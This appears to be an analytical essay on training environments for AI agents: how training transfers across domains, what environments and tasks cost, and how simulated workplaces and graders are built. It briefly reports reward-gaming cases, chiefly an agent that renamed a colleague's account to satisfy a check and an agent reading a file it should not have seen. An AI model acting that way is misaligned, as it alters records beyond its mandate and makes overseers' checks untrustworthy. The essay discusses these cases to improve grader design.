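The number of environments is a useful measure only if most of them work. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examines TMax, a public collection of roughly 15,000 synthetic environments for command-line work. The researchers screened each environment for eight kinds of flaw, such as a grader that accepts bad work or instructions that don't match what the grader checks, and found at least one flaw in more than 60% of them. They then had GPT-5.4 try each of the tasks that passed this screening twice and dropped those it failed both times, which left about 3,500.

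Training on this remainder, less than 30% of the collection, produced larger improvements than training on the whole collection. Averaged over models with 2 to 27 billion weights, the gain from reinforcement learning was 106% larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, both tests of command-line work. This fits the earlier arithmetic on false passes, in which a few undeserved rewards could outnumber the deserved ones.

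The filtering may not account for all of the improvement. Yao and colleagues also penalize an agent for repeating commands that yield no new information, and that penalty could have helped by itself. Either way, the improvement came from better scoring rather than from a wider range of work.

To explain what the better scoring taught, Yao and colleagues distinguish skills, such as knowing the right command to install a package, from behaviors that extend over many steps, such as inspecting the files before acting, checking the result before stopping, and giving up on an approach that keeps failing. They argue that models get most of their skills from pretraining and imitation, and that reinforcement learning mainly shapes the behaviors.

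As evidence, they tried to predict from the record of a rollout whether it had succeeded. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Predictions based on behaviors scored 0.74, up from 0.64 before reinforcement learning, while those based on the presence of particular skills scored about 0.55. This is only a correlation, and an easy task might produce both a tidy rollout and a success. If the theory is right, it explains how practice in one domain could help in another, because checking one's work is useful almost everywhere. It also implies a limit, since an agent that checks its work carefully still can't draft a contract in a body of law it doesn't know.

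### One simulated company

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test of transfer for office work. Its environment, CoreCraft, simulates the customer support department of an online shop for computer parts. It holds more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders, products and policies, and the agent has 23 tools for searching and changing them. A typical task is to check whether the parts in an order fit together, suggest a replacement for one that doesn't, and work out the new price.

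Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open-weight model with 357 billion parameters, on a single pass through 1,000 such tasks, with 16 rollouts per task. Experts had written a rubric for each task, another language model judged each criterion, and the reward was the share of criteria met. On 150 held-out tasks, the share for which GLM 4.6 met every criterion rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. That put it above Claude Opus 4.5 (33.49%) and level with GPT-5.1.

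The held-out tasks use the same fictional shop, tools and return policy as the training tasks. In He and colleagues' terms, they are new tasks in an old world. The outside benchmarks are more informative.

| Test | Before | After | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out CoreCraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% | 1.7 |
| Parallel function calls (BFCL) | 91.0% | 95.5% | 2.1 |
| Simple function calls (BFCL) | 91.5% | 93.5% | 1.3 |
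| Retail customer service (τ²-Bench) | 68.7% | 76.1% | 1.5 |
| Long tasks in 32 applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8% | 25.6% | 1.5 |

Measured in odds, almost all of the improvement carried over. This is less surprising for τ²-Bench, which also involves customers of a shop, than for Toolathlon, whose tasks include grading coursework and managing clusters of servers. The model also became more reliable on Toolathlon, where the number of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19 out of 108. It took an average of 33 steps per task, up from 28, which may mean that it had learned to keep looking and to check what it found. If so, the result fits the theory that reinforcement learning teaches behaviors.

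Mehta and colleagues credit the realism of the environment, its expert rubrics and the variety of its tasks. The experiment can't support that claim, because they didn't train a second copy of GLM 4.6 in a cruder environment. One with invented policies and careless rubrics might have taught the same persistence. They leave that comparison to future work, along with a test on other base models. They also work for Surge AI, which sells environments of this kind and has an interest in the conclusion that realism is worth its price.

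The company's interest is a weaker reason to doubt the scores themselves, since other organizations built the outside benchmarks. The result is good evidence that training in one simulated workplace can help an agent in another, but it gives buyers little help in deciding which features of a workplace to pay for.

### Mathematics, code and logic puzzles

CoreCraft and its outside tests all involve calling software tools. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for transfer between less similar kinds of reasoning. They trained copies of the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, code or logic puzzles, then tested each copy on all three. The tasks are single questions with checkable answers, so the study is more about practice and graders than about environments. The average scores, in percent, were as follows.

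| Practice | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 |

Each score rose most after practice on the same kind of task. Practice on mathematics raised the puzzle score by 13 points, a quarter of the gain from practice on puzzles, and slightly lowered the code score. Practice on mathematics and puzzles together lowered the code score by more than 22 points.

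Some of this improvement comes from the form of the answers rather than the reasoning behind them. On one of the two puzzle tests, the untrained model scored 0.27%, while a version that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 31.5%, so the low score probably reflects answers in the wrong form more than bad logic. Practice on code raised the untrained model's score to 31.2%. On the other puzzle test, which requires working out who is lying, the same practice lowered the score from 17.9% to 13.9%. There is little evidence here that logical skill transferred from code to puzzles.

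The damage to coding also looks like a problem with the form of the answers rather than a lost skill. After practice on competition problems, the model's score on HumanEval, a test in which it writes short Python functions, rose from 70.1% to 82.0%. On MBPP, which also asks for short Python functions, it fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. A loss of programming ability should have lowered both scores. Li, Pan and colleagues found that a copy trained only on puzzles scored 3.0%, 51.8% or 64.4% on MBPP, depending on the standard text placed around the question. An agent that answers in the wrong form still fails, but a developer can fix that much more easily than a lost skill.

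Formatting alone can't explain other results, which show how narrow the learning can be. In the CountDown game, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. Training on the game raised the model's accuracy from 1% to 77%, while training on competition mathematics left it near zero. Training on grid puzzles didn't help the model solve puzzles about liars. It solved 16.6% of them, compared with 94.3% after training on the liar puzzles. For a model this small, a task with unusual rules needs its own training data, even when a very similar domain already has plenty.

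Mixing all three kinds of practice gave the best overall average, 56.6%, but the puzzle score was only 49.7%, compared with 62.0% from practicing puzzles alone.

### When the topic matters less than the grader

A newer experiment, *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), found much wider transfer, though only in one direction. It varied the questions a model practices on separately from how its answers are graded, two things that usually change together. The questions were competition mathematics, questions from many academic subjects, or ordinary chat requests with no correct answer. The grade came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which one they would prefer. Each copy of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights practiced on about 5,000 questions. Scores are in percent.

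| Questions | Score from | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

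Scores in the mathematics and code columns hardly change with the kind of practice. A model that practiced only on chat, and never saw a correct answer, did about as well at mathematics as one that practiced on mathematics. Practice on mathematics also raised the code score by 24 points, consistent with the HumanEval gain in the experiment by Li, Pan and colleagues. The topic mattered a little on the hardest competition problems, where the model that practiced on mathematics scored 14.3% and the one that practiced on chat scored 11.7%.

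The most likely explanation is that the model already had most of the ability from pretraining and that nearly any reinforcement learning brought it out. Training on 1,000 chat requests raised the HumanEval score to 83.5%, and training on 5,000 raised it no further. Better formatting explains little of the improvement. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH500 and found that mistakes in reasoning fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while correct reasoning in the wrong format was rare throughout.

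This makes it harder to measure the value of coding environments by training a model in them and seeing how much its code scores rise, because some of the rise might have come from practice of any kind. The problem is greatest for raw pretrained models like this one and smaller for models that have already had a lot of training. Even so, a careful experiment would compare practice on code with an equal amount of practice on something else, as well as with no practice.

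The results were different for open-ended requests. Training by checking final answers left the AlpacaEval score between 30% and 35%, whatever the questions were about. Training with a reward model raised it much further, but only when the questions left room for better and worse responses. Yin and colleagues got the same ranking with a different judge, and the model trained on chat also scored higher on a second benchmark that corrects for length and formatting.

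When a program can check the answer, practice in other domains may therefore be a decent substitute. For open-ended work, the developer needs a grader that assesses the quality of the whole response. However, AlpacaEval is a poor stand-in for professional work. It measures which response a judge prefers, and a client can prefer the worse of two legal memos. The test may also favor models trained with the reward model, which learned to predict preferences too. The experiment also didn't include any models that used tools or worked over several steps.

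### What partial transfer means for the strong claim

Experiments find that practice on programming partly carries over to other domains, but they disagree about how much. If it carried over completely, a lack of environments couldn't be the main reason other domains lag, since years of practice on code would already have improved agents' performance there too. The strong claim that it is the main reason would look plausible if nothing carried over.

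Partial transfer weakens the strong claim because it shrinks the share of the gap that new environments could close. Suppose practice in a simulated accounts department would raise an agent's accounting score by 20 points, but training on programming has already provided 5 of them. The missing environments then account for 15 points of the agent's lag. If its accounting score is 40 points below its programming score, something else must explain the other 25.

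Gains within a domain are also limited. After training in CoreCraft, GLM 4.6 still failed 63% of tasks there. Raising its success rate to 80% would take between three and four more improvements as large as the first, measured in odds. Mehta and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 tasks, once each, so a larger effort would surely go further, but the returns to additional environments and rounds of practice shrank wherever researchers measured them.

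If Yao and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning mostly shapes behaviors, environments can't replace the documents and worked examples that models learn a domain's skills from.

The results on narrow tasks suggest the opposite. Scores on CountDown rose from 1% to 77% with training on CountDown itself, but did not improve with training on related mathematics. If much professional work also depends on local rules that no other domain teaches, the strong claim could be right for that work. Nobody has shown which parts of law or medicine resemble CountDown and which resemble ordinary mathematics.

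These experiments support the weak claim better. In all of them, agents that practiced a kind of work improved at it, often by a lot. This practice usually helped more than practice on something else. The main exception was the mathematics and code scores reported by Yin and colleagues.

### From small models to frontier models

Apart from GLM 4.6, the trained models in these experiments have at most 32 billion weights, and many are raw pretrained models. A small model still has to learn basic habits, such as giving an answer in the requested form, calling a tool correctly, and carrying on after an error message. These habits carry over to almost any task, but leading models already have them, so transfer could be smaller at the frontier than in these experiments. It could also be larger, because a model that knows more has more knowledge to combine with a good habit. In the mathematics runs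 by He and colleagues, the exponent for environments was 0.38 for the smallest model and 0.43 for the largest, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true value may not have changed.

Leading developers also start with models that have already practiced in many environments. If a model has practiced in 100,000, adding 1,000 more would remove about 0.4% of the reducible loss on the fitted curve for environments, which would hardly be worth paying for. But the curve treats all environments as interchangeable. A programming agent would surely learn more from its first environment set in an accounts department than from one more repository, though an experiment with versions of a Python tool can't show how much more.

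The harm that training in one domain did to another may matter less for large models. Li, Pan and colleagues saw the biggest drop in coding when the training mixture contained no code, and a company that sells a programming agent has good reason to include it. A larger model may also have more capacity for several kinds of work at once.

The most serious limit is probably the length of the tasks. Rollouts averaged 18 steps in the code-repair runs of He and colleagues, and Yin and colleagues used single responses. Leading agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Over a job that long, an agent has to keep track of instructions, notice when they change and recover from its own mistakes. Short exercises give it little practice at any of these.

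## Interviews and prices: what environments cost

The companies that train leading models know better than outside researchers what limits the supply of good environments, but they publish little about it. The fullest public account is still the January 2026 newsletter by Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people, nine by call and nine in writing. They asked what environments and tasks look like, how developers use them, what makes a good one and where the field is heading.

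Eighteen people is a small sample when Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 startups selling environments that same month. The interviewees are anonymous, and the founders among them have a reason to describe environments as valuable and hard to make. They also see only part of the market. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say whether customers use an environment for reinforcement learning or to produce recordings for imitation.

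### What developers pay

| Purchase | Reported price | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 | Several interviewees |
| One especially complex software task | $20,000, rarely | Interviewees |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Contract with a vendor | $300,000 to $500,000, or seven figures a quarter | One researcher and one founder |
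| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the shared price | Two founders |

Tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000 each, so a $300,000 contract would buy 150 of the most expensive ones, and a $500,000 contract would buy 2,500 of the cheapest. Even a $200 task costs thousands of times as much as a bug that SWE-smith generated automatically.

The price of a copy depends on how much of the original it reproduces. A copied food-delivery site needs a menu, a cart and a checkout page. A copy of Slack, the workplace messaging program, is more useful if colleagues' messages can arrive while the agent is working. Kourabi and Patel give the example of a programming task in which someone asks for a different feature halfway through. Cheap copies may not be worth buying. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many vendors deliver AI-written websites that are too buggy to train on.

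The premium for exclusivity makes sense because an exclusive sale prevents the vendor from reselling its work. According to ChinaTalk, which reported the same multiple in November 2026, selling a finished environment to another customer costs practically nothing. A vendor that expects five buyers would therefore want about five times the shared price to sell to only one. Environments also lose value as models improve, so vendors have to find buyers quickly. Chinese developers have reportedly bought the same environments as OpenAI and Anthropic, which spares them from testing bad ones.

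According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic is often a new vendor's first customer and works with more than a dozen vendors, probably to push prices down through competition. OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall, and has been building its own team of experts to avoid paying the vendors' margins.

### Revenue in the second half of 2026

The newer figures are mostly company totals, which are little help in estimating the price of a task. The most detailed are for Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers, bankers and other experts to write and grade training material. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*). About 91% came from developers of AI models. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds environments, and said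 its own annual recurring revenue had reached $2 billion (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). That figure is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, while the average month in the first half brought in about $102 million, or $1.2 billion a year.

Much of this money pays for other kinds of expert data. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Explores Stake in AI Data Provider Mercor At $20B Valuation* reports that the chipmaker Nvidia paid tens of millions of dollars in one quarter for legal, financial and scientific data. ChinaTalk writes that American companies sell Chinese developers about half a billion dollars' worth of data, including some environments. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this is a Forbes estimate for data labeling in general and that nobody has given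 a separate figure for environments.

The share that goes to reinforcement learning seems to be rising. A manager at the data company Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. Scale AI now licenses ready-made environments. Its catalogue, *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today*, advertises delivery within weeks rather than quarters but lists no prices.

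Investors are also enthusiastic. Mercor raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Bespoke Labs, which simulates companies, complete with code, email and support tickets, has raised $40 million from backers who include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Those employees may know from their own work that environments are effective, but as investors they also profit if other people believe it.

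### The computing bill for one task

After buying a task, a developer has to pay for the model's attempts at it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this second cost. They started with the price of xAI's Grok 4 model, $15 per million output tokens, because a developer that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell tokens at that price. In August 2025, they wrote, a rollout on a demanding task averaged about 100,000 tokens. Lengths were growing about fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 a year later. With groups of 64 rollouts, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, the cost is:

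500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task per training run

Developers use the same task in several research and production runs. Five uses, which Erdil and colleagues consider a conservative number, cost $2,400 in total.

They concluded that a developer would be foolish to save money on tasks. If a task will consume $2,400 in computing, a poor-quality $100 task wastes most of that. They predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task. They also expected developers to rely less on automatic generation and low-paid contractors, and more on full-time experts who spend months on the work.

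Erdil and colleagues wrote this for Mechanize, which sells software-engineering environments, so they would benefit if customers believed it. Five months later, Barber and Denain heard prices that only partly fit the prediction, since they reached $2,000 but still started at $200.

The argument also depends on how much more a model learns from an expensive task. Suppose a developer can buy a task for $200 or a better one for $400. If computing for either task costs $2,400, choosing the better one raises the total cost from $2,600 to $2,800, so it is worth buying if the model learns at least 8% more from it. If computing costs only $160, the total rises from $360 to $560, and the model has to learn at least 56% more.

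Token prices have fallen a lot since then. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* quotes an index that fell from more than $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents on September 5.

| Price per million tokens | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| $15 (Grok 4, August 2025) | $480 | $2,400 |
| $2 (index, June 2026) | $64 | $320 |
| $0.99 (index, September 2026) | $32 | $158 |

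The last row is probably too low for a leading developer, because the index isn't the output price of a frontier model. Rollouts may also have become longer. At 2.5 million tokens each, the five runs would cost $792 even at 99 cents per million tokens. The formula also omits the cost of updating the model's weights. ChinaTalk cites a study in which rollouts took more than 70% of the time in this stage of training, so including the updates might raise the cost by as much as 43%.

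Some of the difference comes from using a selling price instead of a cost. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At that margin, tokens that sell for $2,400 would cost about $360 to produce. The selling price is still the right measure for a company that has to turn customers away for lack of chips, as Anthropic says it must.

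Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research gave a lower estimate in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He estimated that a hard software task takes $10 to $1,000 of computing, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to $1 each. Mechanize's five uses amount to 320 rollouts, which is within his range, so the disagreement is mostly about the price of a rollout. Mechanize's figure is $7.50 per rollout, but at the September index price it would be about 50 cents. A reader of the Redwood Research post objected that training might take 10,000 rollouts, from 100 updates with about 100 rollouts each. But a single task would need that many only if every update used it, and developers normally spread training over many tasks.

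### A budget for one new domain

Suppose a developer wants agents to handle insurance claims. It buys 1,000 tasks, as many as Mehta and colleagues used to train GLM 4.6 in their simulated computer-parts shop. It also needs a faithful copy of an insurer's claims software and copies of five simpler websites, such as a repair garage's booking page. The budget assumes $1,000 per task, near the middle of the interviewees' range.

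That price includes the experts' pay. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, 茄子 reports, so the budget allocates the same share of the task price to experts. Mercor's experts earn up to $100 an hour, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Business Insider. At that rate, the experts' share covers a little under seven hours of work per task. The budget also assumes that the developer spends one hour checking each task, at $100. Its computing cost ranges from the September index price to Mechanize's original figure.

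| Item | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks | Cost per task at higher volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | $400,000 | $400,000 | Falls from $400 to $40 |
| Experts' time | $667,000 | $6.67 million | Unchanged |
| Vendor's management, quality control and profit | $333,000 | $3.33 million | Unchanged, or higher |
| Developer's own checks | $100,000 | $1 million | Unchanged |
| Computing, five uses | $0.16–2.4 million | $1.6–24 million | Unchanged |
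| Total | $1.7–3.9 million | $13–35 million | Falls by 9% to 22% |

Only the environments get cheaper per task, and even that saving is optimistic. Each of the six copies would have to support about 1,700 tasks, far more than the hundreds Barber and Denain mention, and many of those 1,700 would probably be near-duplicates. He et al. found that models learn more from new environments than from new tasks in old ones, so a developer that wants variety has to keep paying for new environments.

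Experts could save time, as Greenblatt expects, by writing templates that each produce many similar tasks. But agents probably learn less from each similar task, so the time saved per task overstates the time saved for a given amount of learning. Computing gets cheaper when token prices fall, regardless of volume. With exclusive rights, the $1.4 million purchase of environments and tasks would cost between $5.6 million and $7 million.

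The same items would cost much more in some domains, such as medicine, which needs physicians' time, or chemistry, which needs laboratory work. But for office work the total is tiny for a leading developer. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and the claims budget is less than 0.1% of that.

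A developer could therefore easily afford environments for dozens of such domains, and some may have already bought them. If a domain still lags, the price of a first set of environments is probably not the reason. Agents may need far more tasks than this budget covers, or good enough tasks may be hard to buy. The strong claim holds only if one of these is true. Otherwise, something other than environments is holding the domain back.

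### Why checking is harder than hiring

The people Barber and Denain interviewed describe quality as a bottleneck. One founder said the "number one bottleneck" was maintaining quality while producing more tasks. Finding experts isn't that hard, the founder said, but managing them and checking their work is. Another said this difficulty kept the company from earning more.

Mercor's numbers support the first half of that. Minfin reports that the company pays more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day, or about $50 each on average. Most of them must be working a few hours a week at most, so Mercor has plenty of people on call.

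Each task may need several rounds of checking, and the work takes more than domain knowledge. A claims expert can judge whether a payout is correct but may not notice that the agent found the approved amount in a file it should never have seen. One researcher suggested that heavy users of current models can be better than AI researchers at finding what those models can't yet do, but few people have both that experience and years in insurance.

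Contractors' motivation is also a problem. People hired for their judgment can have a language model write the task or rubric instead, so a developer may pay expert rates for a grader that reflects a model's existing judgments. A researcher at one of the newer developers called this a central worry. The work may encourage such shortcuts. Minfin cites a Business Insider survey of more than 60 data workers, many of whom found their jobs monotonous and chaotic.

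Faulty tasks that reviewers miss can make up a sizeable share of what the developer receives. Suppose experts submit 1,000 tasks, of which 300 are faulty, and reviewers catch four out of five of the faulty ones. The developer receives 760 tasks, and 60 of them, or 8%, are faulty. If submissions then grow to 10,000, with the same share faulty, and the vendor's overstretched reviewers catch only half of the faulty ones, 18% of the delivered tasks are faulty. These rates are invented, but flaws were even more common in the public collection that Yao and colleagues screened.

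Software is easier to check than insurance, an advantage the price list doesn't show. A software project's own tests do part of the checking, and the developer's staff can judge the rest. In insurance, the developer would have to trust an outside expert or hire a second one to check the first.

Vendors may be automating some of this work. PYMNTS reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, but not how much of that goes to quality control. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic has built a platform for dealing with its vendors and requires most of them to use particular software frameworks. This makes deliveries easier to run and compare, but it doesn't show whether an insurance expert, for example, wrote a sensible rubric.

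### A billion dollars beside the computing budget

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the $19 billion they expected OpenAI to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. A billion dollars is about 5% of that.

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), so $1 billion for environments would equal about 14% of that amount. In the first half of 2026 alone, it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. At that rate, $1 billion a year for environments would equal less than 6%. Anthropic's computing spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so spending on environments would have to grow just as fast to keep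 its share.

The report was about a discussion, and actual spending may have been quite different. A billion dollars would have been a lot for this market. Model developers together paid Mercor about $560 million in the first half of 2026 for all kinds of expert data. At the interviewees' prices, a billion dollars would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, which is hard to reconcile with vendors struggling to check a few thousand.

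Developers might spend only a small share of their budgets on environments because they can't buy enough good ones at any reasonable price, even though more would help. The small share is equally consistent with developers having decided that extra environments aren't worth much, so spending figures alone can't show how important environments are.

Secrecy also affects what vendors can charge. In spring 2026 hackers claimed to have stolen data from Mercor and allegedly offered it for $1 million, without exclusive rights. Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1 million every day. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, reportedly for fear that the theft had exposed its methods. Buyers and sellers both have so much to lose from disclosure that they have little reason to publish the prices that would settle these questions.

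### Would better environments speed up progress?

In September 2025, Greenblatt argued against some people's expectation that AI abilities would jump once developers replaced their early, badly made environments with good ones. He expected better environments to drive a substantial part of future progress, but thought they had already driven a substantial part of past progress. If environments contributed, say, a third of last year's gains and contribute a third of this year's, the pace stays the same. It rises only if environments improve faster than before and nothing else slows down.

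More broadly, he argues that a steady trend consists of many advances, each of which looks dramatic to the people working on it, and that progress would slow without them. He counts perhaps two advances that broke the trend in about 20 years: deep learning at scale, starting with the image-recognition system AlexNet, and possibly the pretraining of language models, starting with GPT-1. He thinks reasoning models pushed progress only somewhat above the trend.

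One objection is that developers had hardly begun to improve their environments in 2025, so the benefits were still to come. Scale AI's rapid shift toward reinforcement learning over the following months somewhat supports this. Greenblatt answers that the people and money have to come from other work that was nearly as useful, so the net gain is small. That seems right for a company moving engineers from one kind of coding data to another. It is less convincing when a company builds its first good environment in a neglected field, where the early gains could be much larger than the value of the work it gave up.

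Another objection is that AI models could build the environments. Greenblatt expected this to help gradually. He guessed that engineers need a few days to build a new class of good environments, and that agents might need about three years before they could do this reliably on their own. The objection has become stronger since then. Alibaba's agents have built more than 800,000 coding environments, and ChinaTalk suggests that a developer might soon be better off having GPT-6 Astra make an environment for slide decks than buying one. But both examples come from work that models already do fairly well. A model that doesn't know how an insurer settles a disputed claim can't be relied on to write a grader for that task.

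Greenblatt was also tracking progress in software engineering on self-contained tasks that are easy to check, rather than asking why some domains lag. A developer that moved half of its environment budget from programming to accounting might slow that progress slightly while greatly improving its accounting agent. Environments could therefore explain much of the difference between domains without speeding up overall progress. The Scale AI manager interviewed by Kantrowitz saw something like this in early 2026, when models were diverging as some developers concentrated on programming and others on business or consumer tasks. He added that reinforcement learning generalizes only to a limited extent, though a company that sells environments one domain at a time would benefit if its customers believed this.

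## Business operations: copying the workplace

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her coffee grinder arrived broken and asks for a refund. The employee who handles this finds the order, checks whether anyone has already refunded part of it, looks up the rule on damaged goods, perhaps asks the warehouse about other grinders from the same shipment, pays the refund and closes the ticket. A training environment for refunds needs a working copy of everything the employee uses.

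| Part | In the refund example | How hard it is to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Linked systems | Orders, payments, stock and support tickets, connected so that a refund also changes the order's status | Cheap in a simple version |
| Records | Thousands of orders, with a duplicate customer account and a partial refund that someone mentioned only in an email | Clean records are cheap, but realistic errors require knowing how errors arise |
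| Written policy | Refunds within 30 days, or later for damaged goods | Cheap, since a model can draft one |
| Unwritten policy | Managers waive the limit for regular customers | Expensive, because someone who did the job has to remember it |
| Other people | The customer, and a warehouse colleague who answers questions | Cheap to run but hard to make reliable |
| Grader | The right amount reached the right card once, and nothing else changed | Cheap if only one final state is acceptable |

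Most workplace software is cheap to imitate because an agent needs only a few of its functions to do a task such as handling refunds. A faithful copy of a large product, though, can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The parts of a workplace that are expensive to copy depend on what people learn by doing the job.

### Simulated customers and colleagues

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in customer-service environments from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. One is a retail shop with 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 13 tools for reading or changing the records. To add a phone company, the researchers had language models write the specification, database, tools and tests, then corrected the code by hand until the tests passed.

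After that, making new tasks took almost no extra work. The researchers wrote 15 groups of small faults, such as a phone left in airplane mode. Each fault comes with functions that create it, fix it and check whether the service works again. Combining the faults gave 2,285 tasks. A program confirmed that each task was unsolved at the start and solved after the known fix, much as SWE-rebench runs a project's tests before and after the human repair. But the phone company in these tasks has only four customers and nine lines, so an agent encounters little of the disorder in a real customer database.

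The simulated customer is less dependable. GPT-4.1 played the part from written instructions, and reviewers found mistakes in 40% of the retail conversations they checked. In 12% of all the conversations checked, the mistake made the task impossible, so an agent in training would lose its reward however well it worked. The rate of these critical mistakes was 6% for the phone company, where the customer has a simulated phone whose settings limit what the customer can do and report. A customer with a broken grinder is harder to constrain because a program can't look up the grinder's settings.

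Leaving the customer out would simplify the environment but remove much of the task's difficulty. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to talk a customer through the repair than when it controlled the phone itself, and the drop for OpenAI's o4-mini was 25 points.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulated a whole software startup. It replaced commercial products with open-source ones, such as RocketChat for Slack and ownCloud for Google Drive. Language models played the colleagues, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. Twenty students, engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours on the 175 tasks and the shared systems, or about 17 hours per task. At $100 an hour, that would be about $1,700 per task, near the top of the range that environment vendors usually charge.

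One agent in the startup couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to question, so it renamed another user to match. A grader that checked only whether someone with the right name had received a message would accept this, even though an employee now had the wrong name. To catch changes like this, the grader for refunds has to compare the whole database with its starting state, as well as look for the payment.

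However, a strict comparison can fail good work. In *ThinkingBox-Bench*, a set of 516 support tasks described in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), a rollout passes only if the final records match a stored answer. An agent that makes the right decision but enters it with a nonstandard field value fails. This is fair only if the shop uses that field, for example to count damaged goods by code.

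The best agent in TheAgentCompany, running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. Agents did better at software engineering than at administration or finance, although people would find many of the office tasks easier. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because developers had concentrated on coding, and because models had seen plenty of public code but few private company records. All the tasks use the same simulated company, so the gap can't come from one department having a better simulator. It could partly come from the software used in the tasks, since agents struggled most with the chat program and the online office suite.

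### Work that experts recreate

A convincing merger file is harder for researchers to invent than a database of orders. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turn their own work into tasks. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take a professional about seven hours each on average. Each task went through an average of five human reviews.

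Other professionals compared the agent's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. On a subset of 220 tasks, they judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, at least as good 47.6% of the time. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 in wages. At that rate, grading one group of 64 rollouts would take about 116 hours and cost $5,500, so developers can't use expert grading for much training. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so even a grader that perfectly imitated one expert would give noisy rewards.

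*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on files from simulated professional projects. Mercor recruited 256 experts, including former bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, to build 33 of these projects. For each one, a team took roles such as partner and analyst, with one expert as the client, and worked through the project for 5 to 10 days. The emails, drafts and spreadsheets they produced became the environment, with an average of 166 files per project. Building environments this way is expensive, but it gives the agent records of people working together, with decisions scattered across messages and earlier versions.

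The experts then wrote 480 tasks, each with about four criteria that a language model marks as met or not. On a sample that people had also graded, the model wrongly accepted 1.3% of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 1.9% of the met ones. To make this kind of grading possible, the experts asked mostly for short answers. In 422 of the 480 tasks, the agent only has to reply with a message, such as one giving a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places.

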